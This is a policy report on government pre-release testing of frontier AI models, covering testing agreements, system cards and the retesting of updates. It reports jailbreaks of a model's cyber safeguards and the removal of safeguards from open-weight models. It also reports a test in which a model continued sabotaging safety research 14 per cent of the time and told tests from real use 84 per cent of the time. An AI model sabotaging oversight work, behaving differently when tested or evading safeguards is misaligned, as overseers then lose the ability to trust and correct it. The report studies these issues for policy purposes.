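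Meta also signed the White House Accord in September, but the accord involves no government test. Meta has an indirect link to the American centre through Scale AI, the centre's partner on the DualChem benchmark. Meta paid $14.3 billion in 2025 for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026). Scale's work on the benchmark does not oblige Meta to take the test.

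As of 4 December 2026, no news outlet had reported a signed agreement between Meta and the centre, more than five months after Meta said it hoped to sign soon. In the autumn, MeriTalk still listed five companies, and Meta was not one of them. Meta may have signed privately, but it had good reason to announce an agreement after the press had singled it out for not having one.

### Amazon, Nvidia and newer developers

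Less is known about the other absent companies, partly because officials and reporters have put less pressure on them. The New York Times described Meta as the only "major" developer without an agreement, which left out several American companies that also train models.

**Amazon** was on the Bletchley list through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. It trains its own models, called Nova, and sells access to other companies' models. It has no known agreement with either institute. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements cover their models when customers use them through Amazon, but don't cover Nova.

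**Nvidia**, best known for its chips, also trains the Nemotron models, which it publishes with open weights. It went to the August meeting, so by Nolan's account it accepted the framework, and it signed the accord in September. It has no known agreement with the American centre or UK AISI. Because the framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, accepting it would have had little effect on the models Nvidia releases.

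**Newer developers** include Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, American start-ups founded by former researchers from the big laboratories. Neither is on MeriTalk's list or has a known agreement with either institute. Some smaller companies attended the August briefing, but the reports did not name them. A start-up could have joined the framework without the public knowing.

A commitment can also lapse when a developer loses most of its staff. Inflection AI was on the Bletchley list in 2023, but it stopped competing to build the largest models after Microsoft hired most of its employees in March 2024. Microsoft's agreement covers what those researchers build now, but it would not cover a model that Inflection released by itself.

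### Are the absent companies behind the frontier?

One argument is that the absent companies matter little because the strongest models come from companies with agreements. In May, Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier laboratory was taking part, although Meta was not. Seven weeks later, the New York Times called Meta the last major developer not taking part. Both descriptions can be right only if Meta is a major developer but not a frontier one.

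Press accounts disagreed about how capable Muse Spark was. Herald Business wrote that industry observers considered it broadly competitive with rivals' latest models. Begeek's *Meta isolé face au durcissement du contrôle des IA aux États-Unis* (2026) said that it did not quite reach the level of the most powerful ones. Neither gave scores, but Meta's report did, and the scores differ sharply by subject. The table shows some of them, in per cent, alongside those of three leading models of the time.

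| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 77.5 | 89.9 | – |
| Automating liquid handling in a laboratory (ABC Bench) | 92.3 | 84.4 | 93.1 | – |
| Using biological design tools (BioDesign Tools) | 46.2 | 58.5 | 59.5 | – |
| Hacking challenges (CyBench) | 65.4 | – | – | 93.0 |
| Working with software vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 43.5 | – | – | 66.6 |

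The cyber results support the reply. Muse Spark scored far below Claude Opus 4.6 on both tests. It also failed every scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of longer simulated attacks on which GPT-5.4 averaged 11 per cent. Meta took its rivals' cyber scores from their system cards, and the tests were not identical (Anthropic used 37 of the 40 CyBench challenges). But differences that small could not explain gaps of more than 20 points.

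The reply fails in biology and chemistry. Muse Spark beat GPT-5.4 on seven of the ten capability tests Meta listed, and it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on four and tied it on one. Some of the margins were tiny, such as 49.7 against 49.5 on the VCT test, and Muse Spark was clearly weaker at using biological design tools. Meta left out Claude Opus 4.6 because that model refused too many of the questions. Still, a developer with no known testing agreement released a model about as capable in biology and chemistry as models from OpenAI and Google, which now have agreements.

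The executive order's cyber threshold might therefore not have covered Muse Spark, even though Meta itself rated the model "high risk" in chemistry and biology. An agreement with CAISI would have been a better fit.

Muse Spark 1.1 narrowed some of the gaps. Meta claimed that the model beat Google's latest Gemini on coding and reasoning, though it still trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one public coding leaderboard, according to Weiss. Meta said it was training more capable models. We don't have comparable evidence for Amazon, Nvidia or the start-ups in this section, so the claim that they are behind is plausible but rests mostly on their absence from lists of the leading models.

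Once an institute has tested a stronger model, officials have a fair idea of what a weaker one can do, but they do not know whether the weaker model's safeguards work, because each developer builds its own. Meta's Muse Spark refused 98 per cent of the dangerous biology prompts in one of the company's tests, more than any of the three rivals. But in another, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several messages got the model to break Meta's general content rules 44.6 per cent of the time, against 37.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. That second test left out the extra filters in Meta's assistant and covered many kinds of content besides biology. A government tester could have examined before the launch whether a determined attacker could get past the biological safeguards in particular.

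Leading developers have also sometimes withheld models from testing. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 without giving UK AISI time to test it. The Center for AI Safety described it as the most powerful language model then available to the public.

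## What release documents show about participating developers

Outsiders who want to know which of a participating company's models an institute tested have to check the developer's system card for each release and the institute's own reports. If no test appears in either, the only evidence may be a letter to a parliamentary committee or a minister's answer.

### Eight record-setting models

Between September 2024 and September 2026, 21 models set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from OpenAI's o1-preview to its GPT-6 Astra. The table codes eight leading releases from that run.

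"Confirmed" means that the developer, an institute or a government has publicly stated that a government institute had access to this particular model before release. The statement may come after release. If it mentions only early access, the model still counts as confirmed, because institutes get access in order to test, but the table marks it "access only". "Confirmed only after release" means that the institute got access after the public did. "Not stated" means that the release documents describe no government test, though an institute may have carried one out.

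A release counts from the first day the public could use the model, even if the developer called it experimental. Tests by private organisations don't count, and neither do general assurances. A British minister told Parliament that UK AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief. "Engaged" could mean anything from a full evaluation to a meeting, and the only model the minister named was Mythos.

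| Model | Release | Government testers before release | Risk areas | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | US AI Safety Institute, UK AISI | Not given | Confirmed (access only) |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | US AI Safety Institute, UK AISI | Cyber, biology, software and AI development | Confirmed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | None; UK AISI got it later | Not given | Confirmed only after release |
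| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | CAISI, UK AISI | Cyber, biology and chemistry, safeguards | Confirmed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | UK AISI | Not given | Confirmed (access only) |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | UK AISI and an unnamed part of the US government | Cyber, misalignment, safeguards | Confirmed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | None named | – | Not stated |
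| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | UK AISI | Not given | Confirmed |

Each Fable and Mythos pair shares one set of weights, so it counts as one model. The table omits the other 13 record-setting models because coding them as "Not stated" would require checking each card. The eight models in the table are not a representative sample of the 21, since they include the cases that drew the most attention.

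The evidence behind "confirmed" varies widely. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it said only that it had given both institutes early access to a research version. On 18 December 2024, 13 days after the release of o1, the institutes published a joint report on what they had tested in that model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described some of UK AISI's findings. The institute had found several ways around the model's built-in refusals, including one that got past every layer of protection and that OpenAI was still fixing. When Google announced Gemini 3 Pro, it mentioned UK AISI's early access but didn't explain what the institute had tested.

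A British Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and the institute's director repeated this in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are harder to code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models says three outside private firms, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, tested the cyber safeguards. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, tested how far the model could automate AI research. ITPro relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had also given access to American organisations similar to UK AISI. Those could well include CAISI, but the report doesn't name it or describe a test, so the code is "not stated".

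### Late cards and missing cards

Google had been giving UK AISI its models before release since at least April 2024, but it did not do so with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. It told TechCrunch that it had not published one because the release was experimental. A short card followed in mid-April, and a fuller version at the end of the month mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

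In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that it and other companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies had promised, among other things, to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models. Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI was among the bodies that had checked Gemini 2.5. It acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after the March release.

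Google could therefore truthfully say that a government institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the public had used it first. Under the Seoul text, companies were to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and could decide for themselves what was appropriate, so it did not clearly require anything else. The critics had a stronger case about disclosure, because for several weeks nobody outside Google could have known who had tested the model or when.

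OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, the company's head of safety systems argued that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3, then OpenAI's strongest model.

That is a reasonable argument about capability but, as with Meta's Muse Spark, it doesn't show whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI itself decided that the model fell below the frontier, and that decision also determined whether it would publish a document that might mention a government test. An institute may have tested GPT-4.1 or may never have asked to, and without a system card the public can't tell which.

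### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 was far better documented than either of these models, but the US government still forced it off the market three days after launch.

Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a few vetted partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are filters that detect requests about subjects such as hacking or biology. In Anthropic's own apps, requests that the filters catch go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

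#### What governments tested beforehand

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reproduces several sets of findings from UK AISI. The institute used a different version of the model for each part of its work.

UK AISI measured cyber capability on early checkpoints. Mythos 5 took over one simulated company network from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts, the same rate as the earlier Mythos Preview. On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 21 of 23, and no other model had got further. It failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had managed in 3 of 10 attempts. None of the simulations had human defenders. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was already inside them.

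UK AISI tested a later, pre-release checkpoint for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the wishes of the people using the model. It had the model work as an AI research assistant to see whether it would sabotage safety research. The model never did so on its own. In a harder version of the test, UK AISI started the model partway through a task in which it already appeared to be sabotaging the research. The model actively continued the sabotage 14 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 1 per cent for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

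The model was also better than its predecessors at telling tests from real use. Given pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one a synthetic copy, it correctly told them apart 84 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Mythos Preview. That makes the reassuring results a little harder to trust, although in the first sabotage test the model never mentioned that it might be being tested.

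UK AISI tried to break the final launch version of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to longer tasks in which the model used tools, and the model sometimes completed several malicious steps in a row. They had not reliably got the model to complete a full attack. The institute described these as interim results from a compressed testing window, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

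The card's contents list names no American government tester. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on 12 June, says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic did not name the US agency or give its share of the hours. The public might never have learned that American officials took part if the suspension had not put the company on the defensive.

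The list of chemical and biological evaluations includes no government institute either, though it includes outside work with Deloitte and Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. Yet Anthropic was least sure of its judgment in this area. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

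#### The suspension

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

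The cause of the suspension was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic at first described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, according to IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

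Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. Anthropic had worked with the Commerce Department and CAISI on a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic did not change the underlying model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June.

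Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because several weaker models could spot the same flaws and even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. The company had an interest in that conclusion. Still, the government let the same model back onto the market with an extra filter, which suggests that officials did not think the model itself was too dangerous to sell.

UK AISI had partly broken through the same safeguards before the release, and Anthropic published that finding on launch day. The company had said that it expected narrow jailbreaks, and it relied on monitoring to catch people who used them. No one had settled beforehand how serious a weakness had to be to stop a launch, or who would decide.

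Members of the House of Lords debated this on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A minister confirmed that UK AISI had tested both models before launch. One peer replied that the institute had found ways round the safeguards, including some that could produce instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the launch anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the legal power to delay or block releases. The minister answered that the government had used the findings to advise companies and regulators on their defences, and did not take up the proposal.

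The peer mentioned dangerous substances, but the jailbreak findings that UK AISI contributed to the card concern hacking. Either the peer was being imprecise or the institute had also tested safeguards in an area that the card leaves out.

The Decoder reported that after the suspension, Anthropic promised "government partners" early access to models that advanced capabilities in security-sensitive areas. By September, that early access evidently did not always include UK AISI.

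### The break in British access

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use on 1 September 2026 and kept Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The Financial Times then reported that the company had declined to give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing. ITPro called this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, although Anthropic had also released Claude 3 without a British test in 2024.

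Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, addressed the gap in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. According to Kelly, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's own announcement also limited the model to a set of American organisations, so the company had not singled out the British institute. UK AISI could use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the public version's filters would have interfered with measuring what the model could do in an attack.

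De Zoete also wrote that the institute's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. By that description, UK AISI doesn't aim to test everything its partners release. A missing test may therefore reflect either the institute's priorities or a company's refusal, though in this case the reason is clear from the letter.

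On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. The story is fairly solid because Politico and Bloomberg each had an unnamed official as a source, one American and one British, but nobody has published the request itself. Butcher later called it an order, while Stan, following Politico, called it a request.

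The American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's access earlier in the year. It worked with early checkpoints of Mythos 5 before June and tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release at the start of September. American testers may have gone first both times, shortly before the British, or the official may have presented a new policy as a long-standing one.

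The effect on other releases is unclear. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's article described this as a second time Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute, but it relied on the Politico report, and neither company had confirmed anything.

According to Butcher, The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House's reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The Indian Express reported that Narayan said publicly the next day that UK AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", but he did not name the other models.

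Narayan's statement is good evidence that the institute was testing Argon, a new Google model, but weaker evidence that the block had ended, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. It's also uncertain whether the Argon tests count as pre-deployment testing. According to Business Today, Google had announced the model on 30 September with restricted initial access, so some customers may have had it before the British testers finished.

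Ministers had never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely, and Narayan didn't either. He said he was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country that depends on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last. OpenAI gave better evidence of access to its own models in November, when it said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither statement establishes whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its models.

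### What a system card leaves out

The UK government does not always disclose which models it tests. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or has access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave the same answer in March when asked about the institute's assessment of xAI's Grok (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

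The government has since publicly named Mythos 5, Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. It evidently makes exceptions when it wants to, so its silence about Grok or Meta's models is weak evidence of whether they were tested. There is even less evidence about American tests. Officials helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for weeks, but the table of contents of its system card has no entry for that work.

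As with GPT-6.2 Astra, the tested version of a model can also be one that customers never received. Anthropic ran its own evaluations of Mythos 5 on the final version unless it stated otherwise, while UK AISI measured cyber capability on early checkpoints. For its misalignment tests, the institute used the release versions of the older Claude models but a pre-release version of Mythos 5. The differences between versions may have been small, but if Anthropic improved the model's hacking skills in the last weeks of training, UK AISI's figures would be too low, and a reader of the card couldn't tell by how much. Later updates to a released model create the same problem over a longer period.

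Tests that finish after launch are the easiest to lose track of, because developers publish a model's card on release day and have little reason to update it. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card on 11 and 25 June. The changes included a new description of one set of safeguards, corrected figure labels and American spelling throughout. UK AISI was still trying to break the cyber safeguards when the model went on sale, and neither list of changes includes a final result from that test.

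## How much an untested update can change

OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in eight and a half months. GPT-5.5 scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, although none of the updates below gained as much as 4 points on the one before it. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores, so some rows appear to be off by 0.1.

| Model | Release | ECI | Change from previous model | Change from GPT-5 |
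|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | +2.1 | +5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 | +0.4 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | +2.4 | +8.6 |

For comparison, a later edition of the index from Epoch AI puts o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, 7.0 points above GPT-4o. OpenAI gave o1-preview a new name, and both government institutes got early access to it. Together, the GPT-5 updates added more than 7.0 points. By the index's formula, if GPT-5 scored 50 per cent on a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI, GPT-5.2 would score about 69 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 86 per cent.

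If an institute had tested GPT-5 and then retested only when an update scored at least 4 points higher than its immediate predecessor, it would never have retested. By April 2026, its findings would have described a model 8.6 points weaker than the one on sale. UK AISI does not follow such a rule, and it did test GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities. But its director's stated aim of testing "industry-wide capability jumps" carries a similar risk, because small updates can add up to a large change without any one of them being a jump.

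The gains from one release to the next are also the least certain part of the record. In the later edition, the 90 per cent intervals for GPT-5.4 (154.6 to 158.4) and GPT-5.5 (156.4 to 161.5) overlap. The total gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is more certain, since even the bottom of GPT-5.5's interval is 6.4 points above GPT-5's score. The comparison with o1-preview is less precise, because that model's interval is seven points wide.

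A developer can also update a model without changing its number. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and a new version with the same name in October, which scores 4.3 points higher. That is more than any step in the table, though the interval for the October version is wide enough that there may be no gain. The score for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 1.6 points and then rose by 2.8 across three versions between March and June 2025.

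### Two checkpoints of one model

A general index can hide changes in the skills that governments worry about most. In spring 2026 UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the same simulated cyberattack, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a corporate network. The model can use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that it reads and writes) per attempt. UK AISI estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

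The first checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, an attack on a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first checkpoint had never completed it.

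Ten attempts are too few to prove that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 7 to 65 per cent for the first checkpoint and from 26 to 88 per cent for the second. To tell a 30 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one with reasonable confidence, an institute would need 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint, or four to five billion tokens for each at the full budget.

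One success in ten attempts is enough to show that a model can do something, but ten failures don't show that it can't, because the model could still have a true success rate of about 25 per cent. UK AISI was therefore careful about the first checkpoint's failure at Cooling Tower, and noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network. The newer checkpoint's success showed that Mythos Preview could complete the attack. UK AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always need a new release.

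The choice of checkpoint also affects how much the next model seems to improve. Mythos 5's later result of 6 in 10 matched the newer checkpoint's, but would have looked like a doubling compared with the first one's.

### The same weights, used differently

A model's measured ability can rise even if its weights stay the same, because it also depends on the harness. The harness is the software that gives the model information, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember.

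ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on 3 September 2026, reports the model's results with two harnesses. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. The second harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, and its best score was 99.9 per cent. Those two scores came from different effort settings, but at the same "high" setting the model scored 54.8 per cent with the standard harness, for about $41,000, and 99.9 per cent with the second, for about $19,000.

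OpenAI had published a similar result five weeks earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with the newer model support the basic finding.

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on puzzle games, not cyberattacks, and OpenAI already used both features in its own products. The results are therefore best read as a warning that tests using a plain harness can miss abilities customers already have. The risk after a test is that a developer adds a similar feature without changing the model's version number.

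Users can also get more out of a model by letting it work for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that the leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens.

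*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect more widely, with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Larger inference budgets helped substantially in cybersecurity, mathematics and some software tasks, but little on medical questions. Newer models usually gained more from them. In one version of the experiment, the model learned after each answer whether it was right and could try again up to 999 times. Few office tasks offer such feedback, but someone attacking a computer usually finds out quickly whether an exploit has worked.

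*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper on UK AISI's simulated attacks, reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. As tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford budgets that only well-funded attackers could afford at the time of the test.

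### When companies reassess an update

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a framework for assessing severe risks. All three have revised their rules in recent years, and those rules differ on when an update needs a new assessment.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. It covers new frontier models, major changes to how people can use an existing model, and small updates that unexpectedly make a model much more capable. OpenAI wrote that more frequent releases "require scalable evaluations", meaning largely automated ones. The Decoder noted that the framework came out shortly after reports that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety reviews. The company's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

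Anthropic used to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, combined with improvements in method) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In February 2026 it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) around regular risk reports instead. According to outside summaries, a report is due every three to six months, with a 30-day deadline if a model brings significant new capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent reviewer must examine a report only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the text.

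In 2024, Google DeepMind also set numerical thresholds, aiming to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Its September 2025 framework instead calls for a new assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

The old numerical triggers would probably have missed the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint. UK AISI reported its results for the two checkpoints in April and May 2026, too close together for three or six months of fine-tuning. A later checkpoint of the same model is also unlikely to have used four times the compute. The triggers would also have missed a better harness, because changing the harness requires no training. OpenAI's rule could cover a new harness as a major change in use, and Google's could if the company counted the harness as part of the version.

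The GPT-5 series shows a weakness in the word "unexpectedly". Epoch AI calculates that the best available models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the expected gain between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was about 10 points. The actual gain was 8.6, which is large but not unexpected. OpenAI's rule covers new frontier models separately, so this weakness matters most for updates that the company does not regard as new models. Google's "materially better" standard does not depend on expectations, but Google still decides what counts as material. A company that compares each version only with the last one can conclude every time that the improvement is not material.

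In August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that the unreleased Astra had critical cyber capabilities, based on evaluations "over the past few days". A report every three to six months could come long after a change like that. Under all three frameworks, a company can also reassess an update without involving a government institute.

### The case against testing everything

One objection to retesting is the workload. Epoch AI's list includes 18 closed models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and July 2026, or one every three weeks. With models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, the total is 41, and the list leaves out many minor updates. CAISI had completed only about that many evaluations in total by May 2026. Even UK AISI, with its much larger budget, would struggle to run forty or more full evaluations a year and still build the harder tests it needs.

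Waiting for a test can also be dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic built a new filter to block a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If the company had left the old version on sale during a 30-day government review of the filter, users could have exploited the known weakness throughout the review.

This is a strong argument against making every update wait for a full evaluation, but a weaker one against testing updates at all, because many of the 18 models were smaller or cheaper versions. Only nine scored higher than every model OpenAI had released before. An institute could concentrate on such models, let urgent safety fixes go ahead, and check the fixes afterwards.

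But picking models by their general score can miss some that warrant testing. GPT-5.6 Sol would not have been among the nine because it scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.5. Yet OpenAI limited the launch of the GPT-5.6 family, including Sol, at the government's request.

### Ways to keep up

One remedy is to run a short, fixed set of tests on every update, and a full evaluation if the results change much. UK AISI is working on ways to predict how a model would do with a large token budget from runs with smaller ones. Choosing the tasks is difficult. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the institute's narrow cyber suite every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks could not show further improvement. The Last Ones would be too hard, because neither checkpoint would be likely to finish it with 10 million tokens. Counting the steps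 completed, instead of only finished attacks, would give testers more to compare.

A short test also needs enough different tasks. UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set, so a handful of tasks could make a stronger update look weaker. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets, across a wide range of budgets. Otherwise, testers could mistake a change in their own method for a change in the model.

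A cumulative threshold would deal with the GPT-5 problem more directly. An institute would compare each update with the last model it tested, however many releases came in between. With the same 4-point threshold, an institute that had tested GPT-5 would next test GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 5.9 points higher. It would also test GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 4.8 points above GPT-5.3 Codex in Epoch AI's later edition. The institute would run two new tests over six updates, compared with none under the single-step rule.

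The result depends on which models count. If the institute includes OpenAI's Pro versions, it tests GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro instead, and GPT-5.6 Sol goes untested. A cyber score would suit the institutes' purposes better than a general one, but often only the developer can measure it before release. A cumulative rule therefore requires either honest reporting by the developer or a quick government test.

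Standing access would give an institute each new version as the developer produces it, without delaying the release. UK AISI had something close to this with Mythos Preview, since it received the newer checkpoint after publishing its results for the first. Testers could choose which versions to examine and spread the work over the year. They would also need a record of changes to harnesses, filters and token limits, because the weights would not show these.

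Access of this kind lasts only as long as the company and its government allow it, as UK AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

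## Open-weight releases

Repeat tests and new filters help only while the developer controls the model, and it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 and bring it back with an extra filter. If Anthropic had published the weights, officials could have pressed websites to stop offering them, but anyone who already had a copy could have kept using the model without the filter.

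### What a test can still achieve

Developers protect a closed model partly by training it to refuse dangerous requests and partly by running filters and monitoring on their own servers. Once the weights are public, people who run the model on their own machines can leave out the filters and train the model further until it stops refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars in computing power.

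A test like UK AISI's attempt to break Fable 5's safeguards would therefore reveal little about the risk from an open-weight model. Testers need to find out what the model can do with its safeguards removed. If those capabilities are alarming, the developer can still withhold the model, publish a weaker one, or retrain it without the most dangerous material. It can also delay the release while software companies fix the flaws the model can find.

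All of these options end when the weights are released. The institutes do assess open-weight models, as they did jointly in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But with findings made after the weights are public, they can only warn defenders about capabilities that attackers may already have.

Copies are also hard to trace. Users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without having to disclose where it came from. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship proprietary model on a base from China's Moonshot AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Customers of a closed American product may therefore be using a modified Chinese open-weight model. Anysphere is not among the five companies with announced American testing agreements.

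The House Homeland Security Committee also cites public reports of a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker used a DeepSeek model to power an open-source tool for testing network security. DeepSeek could not cut off an attacker who ran a private copy of its model, and probably would not see the attack.

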